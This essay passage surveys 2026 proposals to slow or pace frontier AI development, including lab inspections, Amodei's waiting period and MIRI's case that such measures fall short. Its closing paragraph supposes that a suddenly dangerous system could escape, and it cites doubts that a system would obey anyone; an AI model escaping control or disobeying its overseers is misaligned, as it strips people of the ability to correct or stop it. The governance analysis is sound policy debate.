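If a complete halt needs this much monitoring, a slowdown might seem a reasonable compromise. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not specify who should inspect whom. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message.

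Others have made similar appeals. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing, according to The Decoder. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that research on controlling AI is limited more by time than by money, chips or energy, and that the United States and China could together provide that time.

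The main attraction is that governments would give up less. Companies could keep improving AI for medicine and other uses while researchers worked on safety and legislators caught up. AI Frontiers also argues that a modest intervention now could prevent a much harsher one after a disaster.

A slowdown may need closer inspection than a halt. Inspectors would have to judge which training is allowed, how much a model has improved, and whether AI is doing too much of the research, and they could not determine any of this from power meters.

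AI Frontiers proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The inspectors could use AI to search this material for violations. The companies already collect most of it, and many record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspections would need no new technology, so they could begin long before secure chips were ready.

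The proposal would reach far fewer organisations than the MIRI draft, and universities would probably not notice it. But it would expose almost everything inside a leading company, including the private remarks of staff. AI Frontiers replies that AI companies' security is so poor that foreign governments can steal their secrets anyway. This argument is weaker than it appears, because an inspector would have lawful and permanent access to all of the material, while a thief gets only part of it, at some risk, and a company can improve its defences against theft.

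Inspectors inside known laboratories would also miss secret ones. According to AI Frontiers, sales records from the few chip suppliers should reveal how many chips exist, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. That should work for new chips, but the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for would remain a problem.

Daley considers a still lighter agreement, in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would set no cap. Each country would get some warning of what the other was building, and inspectors would not have to judge whether a model was too dangerous. The leading country might refuse even this if it expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance.

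### Amodei's plan and its critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the most detailed plan from inside the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and outside tests of frontier developers, place evaluators inside their laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

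For most of this, evaluators would need the same kind of access as auditors under the conditional treaty. For the waiting period, they would also have to monitor the company's own use of the new model, because an engineer could break the rule by asking the model to improve some training code. This would mean monitoring inference, but only inside a few companies, so customers' conversations could stay private.

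Anthropic has already announced a version of the arrangement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. A law could make such access compulsory and let the government choose the evaluators.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to rules an industry has shaped to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. It applies less well to the waiting period, which would most burden the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A government could reduce the risk of capture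 by writing the standards itself and exempting small developers.

Foreign competition is a more serious difficulty. If the United States is about six months ahead, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use up its lead, unless China waited too. The lead might last longer, because Chinese developers would have less to copy while the Americans waited.

Gan modelled a related rule that lets researchers use only AI models that are several months old. In his example, the rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the worldwide chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 87%, because the follower catches up just when AI is most dangerous. Although the scenario is invented, the result is a good reason to negotiate such a rule with China instead of adopting it alone. China would then want proof that American companies were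 waiting.

### Why MIRI thinks less is not enough

Scher and colleagues wrote before the pacing proposals of 2026, but they did consider milder alternatives. They doubt that licences or safety standards can make superintelligence safe, because regulators know no more than companies do about how to align it. An evaluator could confirm that a developer had followed every procedure and still not know whether the resulting system would obey anyone.

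They also reject the hope that society can adapt as it has to other dangerous technologies. Some new weapons, possibly including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where a defence exists, attackers might have the technology first. For instance, governments could eventually secure their computer networks against AI, but for a while AI could probably break into systems that nobody had yet repaired.

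Scher and colleagues do support some smaller steps, but they object to stopping there. They propose reaching their own treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent. Evaluators inside laboratories could be one of those measures, and the experience would be useful to later inspectors.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI becomes dangerous gradually. If each model is only a little more dangerous than the last, and tests reveal the change, evaluators might recognise the problem during a 60-day wait and the government could block the next training run. If a dangerous ability appears suddenly, the company would already have built the system when the wait began, and someone could steal it or it could escape.
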